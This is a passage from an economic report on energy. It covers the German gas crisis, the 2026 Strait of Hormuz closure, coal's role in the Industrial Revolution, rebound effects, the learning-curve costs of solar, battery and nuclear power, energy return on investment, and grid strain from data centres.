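Government policy helped by preserving households' incentive to save gas. Germany paid them a credit based on 80% of their past gas use, so they received support but still saved the full market price of every unit they did not burn. A price cap would have weakened that incentive. In his *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) agreed that the economists had been right but stressed that their models assume governments let prices create this incentive.

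Moll and colleagues attribute only about 13% of the gas savings in 2022 to mild temperatures. They also calculate that Germany could have managed if Russian gas had stopped in April of that year. Its gas stores were still 65% full at the end of the following winter, and would have been about 25% full without the Russian gas it bought between April and August.

However, Germany's solution would not work for the whole world at once. To get more liquefied gas, Europe had to outbid other buyers and divert their cargoes. Importing ammonia also moves the energy demand to the country that makes it. A global shortage leaves fewer options, so the events of 2026 are a harder test.

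### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil supply normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. At 2025 prices, crude oil costs about 2% of world output. If all the oil that uses the strait had disappeared, Hulten's theorem would imply a loss of about 0.4% of world output, and the constant-elasticity function with σ = 0.1 would imply a loss of 1.3%.

Oil had reached $94 a barrel by June, according to MEED's report on the World Bank's forecasts, *Conflict to push global growth to post-pandemic low* (2026). That month the OECD forecast that world growth would slow from 3.4% in 2025 to 2.8% in 2026, according to Salvador's *OECD cuts global growth forecast as energy shock fuels inflation* (2026). It also warned that some countries would fall into recession if the disruption to Middle East energy supplies lasted into 2027. Asian economies that import oil would suffer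 most, according to AsiaOne's *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy* (2026).

Although the disruption continued, the OECD raised its forecast for global growth in 2026 to 2.9% in September and 3.2% in December. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) lists the OECD's explanations, which include government support, other sources of energy, sales from stockpiles and firms' ability to adapt. A boom in AI investment also raised growth, so the small slowdown since 2025 understates the damage from the energy shock.

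Some of this protection is temporary. The OECD warns that energy stocks are now much lower, that many households have been spending their savings and that government finances are under strain. It expects inflation in the G20, a group of large economies, to rise from 3.4% in 2025 to 3.9% in 2026. In October, the head of the oil company Saudi Aramco warned that continued disruption could reduce world growth to 2% and push inflation above 6% (Hodges, 2026, *Aramco CEO warns of 2% GDP growth, >6% inflation*).

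The Gulf's energy exporters have been among the hardest hit. MEED's *Hormuz closure wipes out growth in 2026* (2026) forecasts that the region's economy will shrink by 2% in 2026 and grow by 7% in 2027. These countries have plenty of energy but cannot get it to their customers. Their losses come from missed sales, so a theory of energy as an input does little to explain them.

Fertiliser supply has suffered more than total output. Gulf countries provided nearly a quarter of the world's nitrogen fertiliser exports in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026). Middle East fertiliser exports have fallen by 70%, and analysts expect smaller harvests and higher food prices, according to Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026). If Gulf nitrogen exports fell by the same share,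 the world lost about a sixth of its normal trade in nitrogen fertiliser. The loss was a smaller share of total supply because many countries make their own.

Urea prices rose to their highest level since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. Higher prices encouraged other producers to export more, and China and the United States both increased their nitrogen exports in the first half of 2026. In September, *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026), from the food policy research institute IFPRI, described a mixed picture for prices and supplies.

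The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be the second largest on record, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). But farmers bought fertiliser for many of those crops before prices rose. A shortage would affect the 2027 harvest more, though its effect may be hard to separate from that of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in many farming regions. American forecasters put the chance of a historically strong El Niño in the last three months of 2026 at 83%.

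## Energy use and economic growth over the long run

Wars and embargoes show what a loss of energy does to output within a few years. Over centuries, energy use and output have mostly risen together, and it is much harder to tell how much one caused the other. Historians and economists have argued longest about coal and the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production and lasting growth that began in Britain in the eighteenth century.

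### Wrigley's case for coal

The historian E. A. Wrigley describes all economies before the Industrial Revolution as "organic", because they got nearly all their energy from plants. Food and fodder powered muscles, and wood and charcoal provided heat, even for smelting metal. Land was limited, so growing more firewood left less land for grain or sheep. Adam Smith and David Ricardo therefore expected growth to stop. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley argues that their reasoning was sound, and that Britain escaped the limit by burning coal, which had formed from plants over millions of years.

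The table gives his figures for yearly energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules (thousandths of an exajoule).

| Decade | Human and animal muscle | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 36 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 65 |
| 1700–09 | 60 | 22 | 2 | 84 | 169 |
| 1800–09 | 76 | 19 | 14 | 409 | 517 |
| 1850–59 | 118 | 2 | 26 | 1,689 | 1,835 |

Energy use per person rose from about 0.65 kilowatts to more than 3 kilowatts. People in Britain use roughly the same amount now, though they are about nine times richer than in the 1850s.

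Wood could not have supplied this much energy. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) quotes Wrigley's estimate that matching the energy from British coal in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, over a quarter of the country. Britain made 2.5 million tonnes of iron in 1850. Woodland covering half the country could have produced enough charcoal for at most 1.25 million tonnes a year, according to the Economics Observatory.

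Coal also needs far less land than wood to supply the same energy, which makes it worth carrying further. In Moreno Cruz and Taylor's model in *A Spatial Approach to Energy Economics* (2013), a city can bring in a fuel from twice as far away if each hectare yields twice as much energy. The city can then draw on four times the area, so it gets eight times as much energy in total.

### The case against coal

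Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They infer that miners could have produced far more coal before 1760 if there had been buyers for it. Their evidence is that mining companies in north-east England paid landowners only about 10% of the coal's price at the mine for the right to dig it. If people had expected deeper coal to cost much more, the owners of shallow seams would have held out for higher payments or left their coal in the ground.

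They also found that productivity in coal mining rose by only 0.1% a year, and the industry made up 1.6% of the economy. They calculate that output in the 1860s would have been 0.2% lower without that progress, and at least 23% lower without the progress in textiles.

This shows that better mining methods mattered little, but Wrigley's claim is about having coal at all. Clark and Jacks therefore considered a Europe without coal. Replacing just the coal English households burned in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres of managed woodland, nearly all of England's farmland. They assumed Britain would instead have imported timber from the Baltic, at about twice the cost of coal. Fernihough and O'Rourke quote the estimate Clark and Jacks published in 2007, that this would have cost no more than 4% of output even in the 1860s.

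That estimate is probably too low. Households burned only about 35% of the coal, so replacing all of it with timber would have taken some 70 million acres, more than the area of Britain. Buying so much timber would also have raised its price. Like Hulten's theorem, the calculation can badly understate the harm from a large loss.

The two sides disagree less about the early decades of the Industrial Revolution. In 1800 steam provided only 35,000 of the 170,000 horsepower installed in Britain, and many textile mills ran on water. By 1870 steam's share was about 90%. Coal was therefore probably not needed to start the Industrial Revolution, but continuing it without coal would have been very hard. Wrigley himself thinks historians have spent too much time on why growth began and too little on why it didn't stop.

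### When energy was half the economy

Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, explain how energy can limit growth in one period and matter little in another. In Sweden, the value of all energy, including food and fodder, fell from about 90% of GDP in 1800 to just over 10% in 2000. They fitted a growth model to these data and estimated an elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs of 0.64 to 0.69. In this model, better tools and skills add little to output while energy is scarce, but they drive growth once it is abundant and energy itself has little effect.

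They then ran the model again while holding some things at their 1800 level.

| What stays at its 1800 level | Output per person in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Quality of energy (no shift to electricity and other better forms) | 79% of actual |
| Amount of energy | 42% of actual |
| Technology that makes labour more productive | 28% of actual |
| Technology that gets more from each unit of energy | 24% of actual |
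| Amount, quality and technology of energy together | a third of the 1800 level |

The collapse in the last row is unrealistic because the model's population keeps growing until 9 million Swedes share the energy of 2.3 million, with no increase in saving or invention in response. The model also implies that technology made labour less productive before 1900, which Stern and Kander struggle to explain. The long fall in energy's share of spending is better evidence than the exact percentages. Such a fall would be expected if energy was once scarce and hard to replace, though part of it may reflect the shift of work from households to markets.

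### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested the importance of coal with the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. If the new coal-using machines caused growth, cities near coalfields should have grown faster than others after the machines appeared, but not before. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(population) = city effect + year effect + *β* × ln(closeness to coal) × *after*,

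where *after* is 1 once the machines were available and 0 earlier. The city effect removes permanent advantages, such as being a capital. Other terms allow for each country's own growth, access to the sea and how well the land suited crops such as potatoes.

People might have looked harder for coal near cities that were already growing, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also used closeness to Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and formed long before any cities existed. They found no effect of coal before 1750 and a strong one afterwards, which appeared later outside Britain. From this they calculated that coal technology explains about 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900.

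The comparison is convincing, but the 60% estimate is much less so. Fernihough and O'Rourke define closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, so their calculation compares actual Europe with one where every city is 10,000 kilometres from coal. A benchmark of 1,000 kilometres would give a smaller percentage, and the data can't show which benchmark is right. The estimate is also less convincing because some of the people who moved to coalfield cities would otherwise have moved to other cities. The abstract of the version they published in 2021 reports the faster growth near coal but gives no percentage.

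Coal may have affected population even earlier. *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, by Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz, studies English counties from 1086 to 1750. It uses the closure of the monasteries under Henry VIII, which changed who could profit from coal, and finds that the switch from wood to coal sharply changed how population grew. Cheap heating could have caused this change without steam engines.

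### Energy and income today

Energy use rises with income, but less than proportionally. In *Energy and economic growth*, Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern (2016) found that a country with 1% more income per person typically used about 0.7% more energy per person, a relationship that was stable across 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. A country with twice the income per person would therefore use about 1.6 times as much energy per person (2^0.7) and about 19% less energy per unit of output (its energy intensity).

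No large rich country uses little energy. Britain and Switzerland are among the rich countries that use the least, at a little over 3 kilowatts of primary energy per person, while India uses about 1 and Bangladesh less than half of that. But energy use varies widely among rich countries. Americans use almost 9 kilowatts each, though their incomes are far less than three times those of the British.

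World energy intensity has fallen by an average of 1.1% a year over the past 75 years, according to the Energy Institute's long-run figures. It fell by about 2% a year in the 2010s and more slowly after 2019. The IEA's growth figures for 2025 imply a fall of about 1.7%. In 2023, governments agreed to aim for a fall of more than 4% a year by 2030, but the world is not close to that rate.

Rising income explains only part of the decline in energy intensity. World output per person grew by about 1.9% a year over the 75 years, and with an elasticity of 0.7 this would reduce intensity by about 0.6% a year. Another part probably comes from falling intensity in countries that had used energy very wastefully, such as China and the former Soviet republics. Stern, Csereklyei and Rubio (2014) found that intensity typically fell in countries where it had been very high.

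Energy intensity can rise as an economy grows. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, report that output per kilowatt-hour in England and Wales fell from 21 to 11 cents in the early Industrial Revolution. They warn that AI could cause a similar fall. AI's energy use would first have to grow enormously, since data centres use 2% of the world's electricity and less than half a percent of the energy delivered to users.

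### Does energy cause growth?

A country might grow because it gets more energy, or use more energy because it has grown. Good government could also cause both. Economists often try to separate these with a test named after Clive Granger, based on an equation such as

*Yₜ* = *a* + *b* × *Yₜ₋₁* + *c* × *Eₜ₋₁*,

where *Y* is output, *E* is energy use and *t* is the year. If *c* is not zero, last year's energy use helps to predict this year's output, and economists say that energy "Granger-causes" output. They then swap *Y* and *E* to test the other direction.

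Whether energy use predicts output, or output predicts energy use, depends on which other variables are in the equation. Bruns, Gross and Stern found that output tends to predict energy use when the equation includes energy prices. But Stern's 2011 review, *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth*, reports that energy use predicts output when the equation also includes capital and labour. Even a clear result would not prove causation. Making cement and steel for a new factory takes energy before the factory produces anything, so energy use could predict output even though an investor's decision to build the factory caused both.

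Experiments avoid this problem. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram (2020) offered subsidised grid connections to households in randomly chosen communities in western Kenya. Few households wanted one unless it was very cheap, and those that got one used little electricity. Over the next few years, the connections made no meaningful difference to people's income, health or education. In India, Fiona Burlig and Louis Preonas compared villages just above and just below the population cutoff for a national electrification programme. They found little economic benefit in villages of about 300 people, though larger villages seem to have gained more.

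Other studies have found larger effects. Taryn Dinkelman (2011) found that electrification in rural South Africa raised women's employment by about 9 percentage points, probably because women spent less time collecting wood and cooking. Molly Lipscomb, Mushfiq Mobarak and Tania Barham (2013) found large gains in Brazilian counties that got electricity between 1960 and 2000. Neither study was a randomised trial, but both cover more time, and the Brazilian study covers whole local economies. Electricity may not be the binding constraint for a poor family that cannot afford a fridge or a sewing machine even after getting a connection, but it can be for a factory. Hunt Allcott, Allan Collard-Wexler and Stephen O'Connell (2016) estimated that power shortages cut the revenue of the average Indian plant by 5 to 10%.

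### How scarcity steers invention

Energy can also affect growth by changing what people invent. Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020) argue in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* that Clark and Jacks left out this effect. In the paper's model, the supply of wood is fixed, while miners can supply any amount of coal at a constant price. As population grows, wood becomes more expensive and inventors earn more from machines that use coal. If wood is plentiful and population grows slowly, inventors can keep improving wood-using methods, and the Industrial Revolution never happens.

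The model assumes that goods made with coal can easily replace goods made with wood, so inventors turn to the more plentiful fuel. Energy as a whole is much harder to replace with labour and machines, so a shortage makes it so expensive that inventors try to save it.

John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, looked for this effect in American data. With the constant-elasticity production function, one can calculate the level of energy-saving technology as

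*A* = (*Y* ÷ *E*) × (*s* ÷ *γ*)^(*σ* ÷ (*σ* − 1)),

where *s* is energy's cost share and *γ* is a constant. They found that *σ* is close to zero from one year to the next. If it is 0.02, doubling the cost share changes *A* by only about 1%, so *A* is almost the same as output per unit of energy.

Energy-saving technology improved slowly before the oil crisis of 1973 and much faster afterwards. American energy use per dollar of output fell by roughly half a percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and has fallen by about 2% a year since. Progress in saving labour and capital slowed at about the same time, which suggests that some inventors had switched to saving energy. The economy can therefore replace far more energy over decades than it can in a year.

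Because their measure of technology is close to output per unit of energy, it also rises when an economy shifts from making steel to making software. Patents are more direct evidence of invention. David Popp (2002) found that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises American patenting in energy technology by about 3.5%.

### Growing while using less energy

Economists call it relative decoupling when output grows faster than energy use, as it has worldwide for decades. Absolute decoupling, in which energy use falls while output grows, has happened only in some countries, most of them rich.

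The European Union used about 20% less primary energy in 2023 than in 2006, while its economic output grew by more than a fifth. Britain's energy use has fallen by more than a quarter since the early 2000s. American energy use has been roughly flat since 2000, although output has grown by more than 60%.

Part of the European decline merely reflects the switch from coal to wind and solar power. Energy delivered to European users fell by only about 15%. The gas crisis also contributed by shutting chemical plants, which is not an example of growing an economy with less energy.

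Countries can also cut their own energy use by importing goods that take a lot of energy to make. Lukas Hardt and colleagues (2018) studied British industry and services from 1997 to 2013 and found that the largest energy savings came from lower energy use within each sector. The second largest came from moving production abroad, which accounted for most of the savings from changes in what Britain produced.

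Offshoring can't be the whole explanation, however. The carbon dioxide embodied in rich countries' net imports stopped growing in the late 2000s, while energy use in many of those countries kept falling. Energy intensity has also fallen for the world as a whole, which has no net imports. But world energy use is still rising, so rich countries' experience does not yet show that everyone could grow while using less energy.

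### The rebound effect

Using energy more efficiently makes the services it provides cheaper, so people use more of them. Suppose a driver buys a car that needs 20% less fuel per kilometre and then drives 5% further. Fuel use falls to 0.8 × 1.05 = 84% of its old level, a saving of 16% instead of 20%. The extra driving cancels a fifth of the expected saving, so the rebound effect is 20%.

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. This means a rebound of more than 100%, with extra use outweighing the savings from efficiency. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006) found that lamps in Britain became about 1,000 times more efficient between 1800 and 2000, but each person's use of light rose about 6,500-fold, so energy use for lighting rose more than sixfold per person. Rising incomes caused some of this increase,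 so not all of it was rebound.

Such large effects are most likely when a service is expensive and people want much more of it. Richer people already light their homes as brightly as they like, and few would drive twice as far if fuel cost half as much. Studies of driving and household heating typically find that rebound cancels 10 to 30% of the saving.

The effect on a whole economy is larger, because people spend the money they save on other things that use energy, and cheaper energy services help industries grow. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed this research and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern (2021) estimated that in the United States it cancels nearly all of them within a few years. These estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe how much energy an economy would have used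 without the improvement.

Rebound often benefits people, who get warmer homes and more travel from the same energy. But because of it, forecasters should not subtract the full engineering savings from future energy demand. If Brockway and colleagues are right, an improvement that engineers expect to cut energy use by 10% will cut it by less than 5%.

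## How fast the supply of cheap energy can grow

Solar power has become cheaper faster than any other large source of energy, and the price of batteries has fallen even faster. The number of people who can afford fertiliser, hydrogen and fresh water produced with electricity depends largely on how long these prices keep falling, and also on how quickly companies can build power plants and connect them to customers.

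### Learning curves

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, as people now call it, also fits many other manufactured goods:

cost = *C*₀ × (*Q* ÷ *Q*₀)^(−*b*),

where *Q* is the total produced so far, and *C*₀ and *Q*₀ are the cost and the total at the start. The learning rate is the percentage by which each doubling cuts the cost, or 1 − 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, and ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90%.

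Studies of solar panels have found an average learning rate of about 20%, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), Dardour, Ayres and Zamora of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which keeps a database of project costs, estimate 34% for complete solar plants, including installation and permits, and about 25% for onshore wind. In *24/7 renewables* (2026), they quote 18% for batteries.

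These rates don't prove that making more panels makes them cheaper, since cheaper panels also sell better. The rates also vary by region. IRENA estimates 49% for Europe and 22% for China, but European builders probably didn't learn twice as fast. They imported panels that Chinese factories had made cheaper, while Europe's own capacity doubled fewer times. A lower price also doesn't always mean a lower cost. Panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built so many factories that they were selling at close to cost.

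Cost reductions from learning take longer as an industry grows, because each doubling requires more new capacity. By IRENA's count, the world added 511 gigawatts of solar power in 2025 and had 2,392 gigawatts by the end of the year. The IEA's figure is higher, probably because it counts what the panels can produce rather than what the plants can send to the grid. At 511 gigawatts a year, the next doubling would take almost five years and the one after that more than nine. If each doubling cut costs by 34%, a plant that cost $667 per kilowatt in 2025 would cost $440 after the first doubling and $290 after the second.

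In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) mainly use a simpler rule, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar plant have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. If this continues, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. But they calculate that, at present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. When they use Wright's law and assume slower growth, their forecast for 2050 rises to between $12 and $15 per megawatt-hour.

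Dardour and colleagues are more cautious, expecting a solar plant to cost $351 per kilowatt in 2035 rather than the $190 or so that a fall of 12% a year would bring.

### What new power costs

The table gives IRENA's world average costs for plants that opened in 2025, with the cost of building and running each plant spread over all the electricity it will produce.

| Source | Cost per megawatt-hour | Change since 2010 |
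|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | $33 | −71% |
| Solar panels | $44 | −89% |
| Hydropower | $62 | +41% |
| Offshore wind | $78 | −63% |
| Plant matter and waste | $86 | −3% |
| Geothermal | $89 | +53% |

Electricity from new gas plants costs about $53 per megawatt-hour in the United States, where gas is cheap, and close to $100 in Italy, Germany and Japan. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

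China's low costs and large output pull these averages down. Without China, solar power averaged $55 and onshore wind $51. China already builds wind farms that produce power for $27, which casts doubt on Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast that the cost of wind power will level off at around $35. They expect this because the cost of foundations, cables and installation has not fallen in decades.

A solar plant has no fuel to buy, so the cost of its electricity depends heavily on interest rates. Suppose a plant costs $667 per kilowatt, lasts 25 years, produces 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt, and needs maintenance costing 1% of its price each year. Its electricity costs $32 per megawatt-hour if the owner pays 3% interest after inflation, and $57 at 10%. Interest rates for real projects span about this range, from the safest countries to the riskiest. Many poor countries with excellent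 sunshine therefore pay more for solar power than their climate would suggest. In 2025, solar plants became about 6% cheaper to build, but their electricity cost the same as the year before, mainly because finance had become more expensive.

One of the lowest bids so far for solar power, in Saudi Arabia, was $12.90 per megawatt-hour. Weinberg hoped for about the same price from breeder reactors, which would have run day and night.

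### From midday power to steady power

Solar plants in the same region produce most of their electricity at the same time, which lowers its price. In Germany, they sell their electricity for about half the average wholesale price. In the first half of 2025, Brazil's solar plants had to forgo about a fifth of the electricity they could have produced.

A solar plant needs batteries to supply power at night, and extra panels to charge them. The Al Dhafra project in Abu Dhabi will use 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a steady 1 gigawatt, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. The table shows its estimated cost, based on IRENA's average prices for 2025 and assuming 5% interest over 20 years, which comes to an annual charge of 8% of the construction cost.

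| | Amount | Price | Investment | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar plant | 5.2 gigawatts | $667 per kilowatt | $3.5 billion | $32 |
| Batteries | 19 gigawatt-hours | $140 per kilowatt-hour | $2.7 billion | $24 |
| Total | | | $6.1 billion | $56 |

The total is close to the $5.94 billion that Dardour and colleagues assume for the project. They estimate its power will cost about $70 per megawatt-hour, and running costs probably explain most of the difference. Steady solar power in an excellent location therefore costs several times as much as the cheapest midday power, but less than power from new gas plants in many countries.

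The estimate for Las Vegas is higher. Electricity from a 100-megawatt solar plant there costs $43 per megawatt-hour if the owner sells it whenever the sun shines. Spreading the same annual output evenly over every hour and covering 95% of demand takes 592 megawatt-hours of batteries and another 62 megawatts of panels. That raises the cost to $113 per megawatt-hour, of which the batteries account for $40 and the extra panels for $29. Covering only 80% of demand would keep the cost below $80 per megawatt-hour.

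The last few per cent are expensive because they require batteries that sit unused except during rare stretches of cloudy weather. Weinberg thought a solar-powered society would need six days of storage, which is 144 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt of steady power. Batteries now cost less than he assumed, but at $140 per kilowatt-hour, with the same 8% annual charge, that much storage would still add about $185 to the cost of every megawatt-hour.

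Other ways of getting through a cloudy week are cheaper. If a simple gas turbine costs $1,000 per kilowatt, keeping one in reserve adds about $9 per megawatt-hour, plus a little for fuel. Wind also helps, because it often blows when the sun isn't shining. Dardour and colleagues calculate that steady power at a windy site in Namibia would cost $95 per megawatt-hour from wind and batteries, but $60 with some solar panels added. A national grid can combine many such sources, so they regard their figures for single plants as an upper limit on the cost of making solar and wind power steady. However, they use only one year of weather for each site, which may not include the worst weeks.

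Batteries are also getting cheaper. A large installation cost nearly 30% less in 2025 than in 2024 and about 95% less than in 2010. The average lithium-ion pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, and the cheapest packs for storing grid electricity cost $50, according to BloombergNEF, a research company. Complete systems, before installation, averaged $73 in China, $177 in Europe and $219 in the United States, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. At the Chinese price, the batteries at Al Dhafra would add only about $13 per megawatt-hour.

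### Nuclear power and fusion

Nuclear reactors already run day and night, but in many countries their construction costs have risen as more were built. France built dozens of similar reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and the later ones cost more per kilowatt than the early ones. Arnulf Grubler (2010) estimated that the cost more than tripled, though official accounts published later suggest a smaller rise.

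The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. If that cost is repaid over 40 years at 5% interest and the reactors run 92% of the time, construction adds about $115 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, before fuel and staff. China builds reactors for perhaps $3,000 per kilowatt, which adds only $22 per megawatt-hour on the same assumptions. The two countries use similar technology, so physics does not explain the difference.

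Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that much of the rise in American nuclear construction costs came from engineering, supervision and other indirect expenses, and that workers on site got less done per hour than planners had expected. Builders often had to change designs during construction, sometimes to meet new safety rules. South Korea avoided much of this by building the same few designs repeatedly, and its costs fell.

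A solar factory makes millions of identical panels and can try out an improvement within weeks. A reactor builder may finish one plant in a decade, and by then many of the workers who learned from it have left. Several companies hope to solve this by making small reactors in factories, but they would need many orders before anyone could tell whether costs fall as they did for panels.

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, is much further from commercial use. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the fuel received, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, a large international reactor under construction in France, is not due to begin full fusion experiments until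 2039. Some private companies promise power years earlier, but none has yet supplied any to a grid.

A working fusion plant might still not produce cheap power. Fuel is already a small part of the cost of ordinary nuclear power, so cheaper fuel would save little. For fusion power to be cheap, the plants would have to be cheap to build and rarely break down, and nobody has built such a plant yet.

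### Energy return on investment

Low prices do not convince everyone that solar and wind power can replace fossil fuels. Net-energy analysts worry that these sources use up too much energy themselves. They measure this with the energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to build and run it. A share 1 ÷ EROI of the output has to go back into energy supply, which leaves

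net share = 1 − 1 ÷ EROI.

| EROI | Share that goes back into supply | Share left for everything else | Output needed to deliver 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 102 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 9% | 1,100 |

When energy return on investment (the energy produced per unit of energy used to produce it) falls from 50 to 10, the energy left for society falls by only 8%, but another fivefold fall, from 10 to 2, reduces it by 44%. Net-energy analysts call this steep drop at low returns the "net energy cliff".

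The American ecologist Charles Hall developed the idea after studying how much energy fish spend on migration and how much they gain from it. He and his colleagues estimated that the EROI of the world's oil and gas fell from about 35 in 1999 to 18 in 2006, as companies moved to deeper and more difficult fields. In 2009 they argued that oil needs an EROI of at least 3 at the well, because it also takes energy to refine and transport the oil and to build the trucks and roads needed to use it. They later suggested that a society with modern health care and arts might need an EROI of 12 to 14.

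Some people go further and predict an "energy descent", in which the world has less energy every year. They expect oil, gas and coal production to decline within decades. They argue that solar panels and wind turbines could not replace these fuels fast enough, because making them takes coal-fired furnaces, diesel trucks and metals from ever poorer ores. As energy became scarcer, building the replacements would take a growing share of what was left, and economic output would shrink.

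The table shows why the decline in the return on oil and gas that Hall measured, from 35 to 18, did little harm: it raised the share of energy that goes back into supply from 3% to less than 6%. The table also gives little support for a minimum return of 12 to 14, since a fall from 14 to 7 would reduce society's net energy by only 8%. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2019) estimated that fossil fuels return about 30 units of energy at the mine or well for each unit used, but only about 6 by the time they reach users as petrol, electricity and other finished forms. Modern societies therefore already run on a much lower return than the one measured at the well.

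Estimates of the EROI of solar power vary widely. Pedro Prieto and Hall (2013) calculated 2.45 for solar plants in Spain. Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk (2016) got 0.8 for Switzerland, which would mean that panels produce less energy than is invested in them. Marco Raugei and more than 20 colleagues (2017) reworked the Swiss calculation and got 7 to 10.

Most of this disagreement is about which energy inputs to count. Raugei's group counted the energy for making and installing the equipment. Prieto and Hall added roads, fences, insurance and security, often estimating the energy from the money spent. Ferroni and Hopkirk also counted energy for labour and for the cost of capital. Counting this widely is reasonable for judging whether a society can live on a source, but then the same items must count for coal and oil too. Counting the energy that workers buy with their wages is more doubtful,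 because supplying people's homes and cars is what the energy is for.

Storage is a fairer objection. Daniel Weißbach and colleagues (2013) estimated that it would reduce the EROI of German solar power from 3.9 to 1.6. Panels and batteries have improved a great deal since then, and Al Dhafra has much more sun. Suppose that it takes 3,500 kilowatt-hours of fuel to make and install a kilowatt of panels, and 300 to make a kilowatt-hour of battery, roughly in line with published estimates. For each kilowatt of steady power, Al Dhafra then needs

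5.2 × 3,500 + 19 × 300 = 23,900 kilowatt-hours.

Over 20 years, that kilowatt supplies 175,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the EROI is about 7. Counting instead the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity gives an EROI of about 18. Neither figure is near the cliff, though the EROI of a plant in a cloudy country that had to store power for weeks might be.

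There seems to be enough energy to build a replacement for fossil fuels. If solar plants take 3,500 kilowatt-hours to build per kilowatt of capacity, all those that opened in 2025 took about 1% of the world's annual primary energy, and the world could spare several times that. Oil production passed its 2018 level in 2023, although some people had thought the 2018 peak was permanent. Replacing the trucks, ships and steelworks that still need fossil fuels is a real problem and will take decades, but this is a reason to expect a slow transition rather than an inevitable decline.

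### Data centres and the wait for power

Data centres show how power can run short where demand grows quickly. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. That increase of 465 terawatt-hours over five years is smaller than the growth in the world's solar output in 2025 alone.

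The forecast could be too high or too low. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are giving AI harder work, such as making videos or carrying out long tasks as an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Much of the growth is in the United States, where data centres may use nearly 12% of all electricity by 2030, according to a Berkeley Lab projection cited in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that the power going to American data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the grid's capacity has grown by 2%. These rates overstate the strain on the grid because data centres started from almost nothing. They took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% would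 add demand equal to about 1% of grid capacity each year, or half of what the grid has been adding.

New power plants must wait for permission to connect to the grid. Grid operators first study how each plant would change the flow of power and whether the lines need upgrading, usually taking applications in order of arrival. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023 (Gillett 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage are now in the queue, more than twice the capacity of the existing grid (Mills 2026, *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*). Operators have to study all of these projects, including the many that developers will never build.

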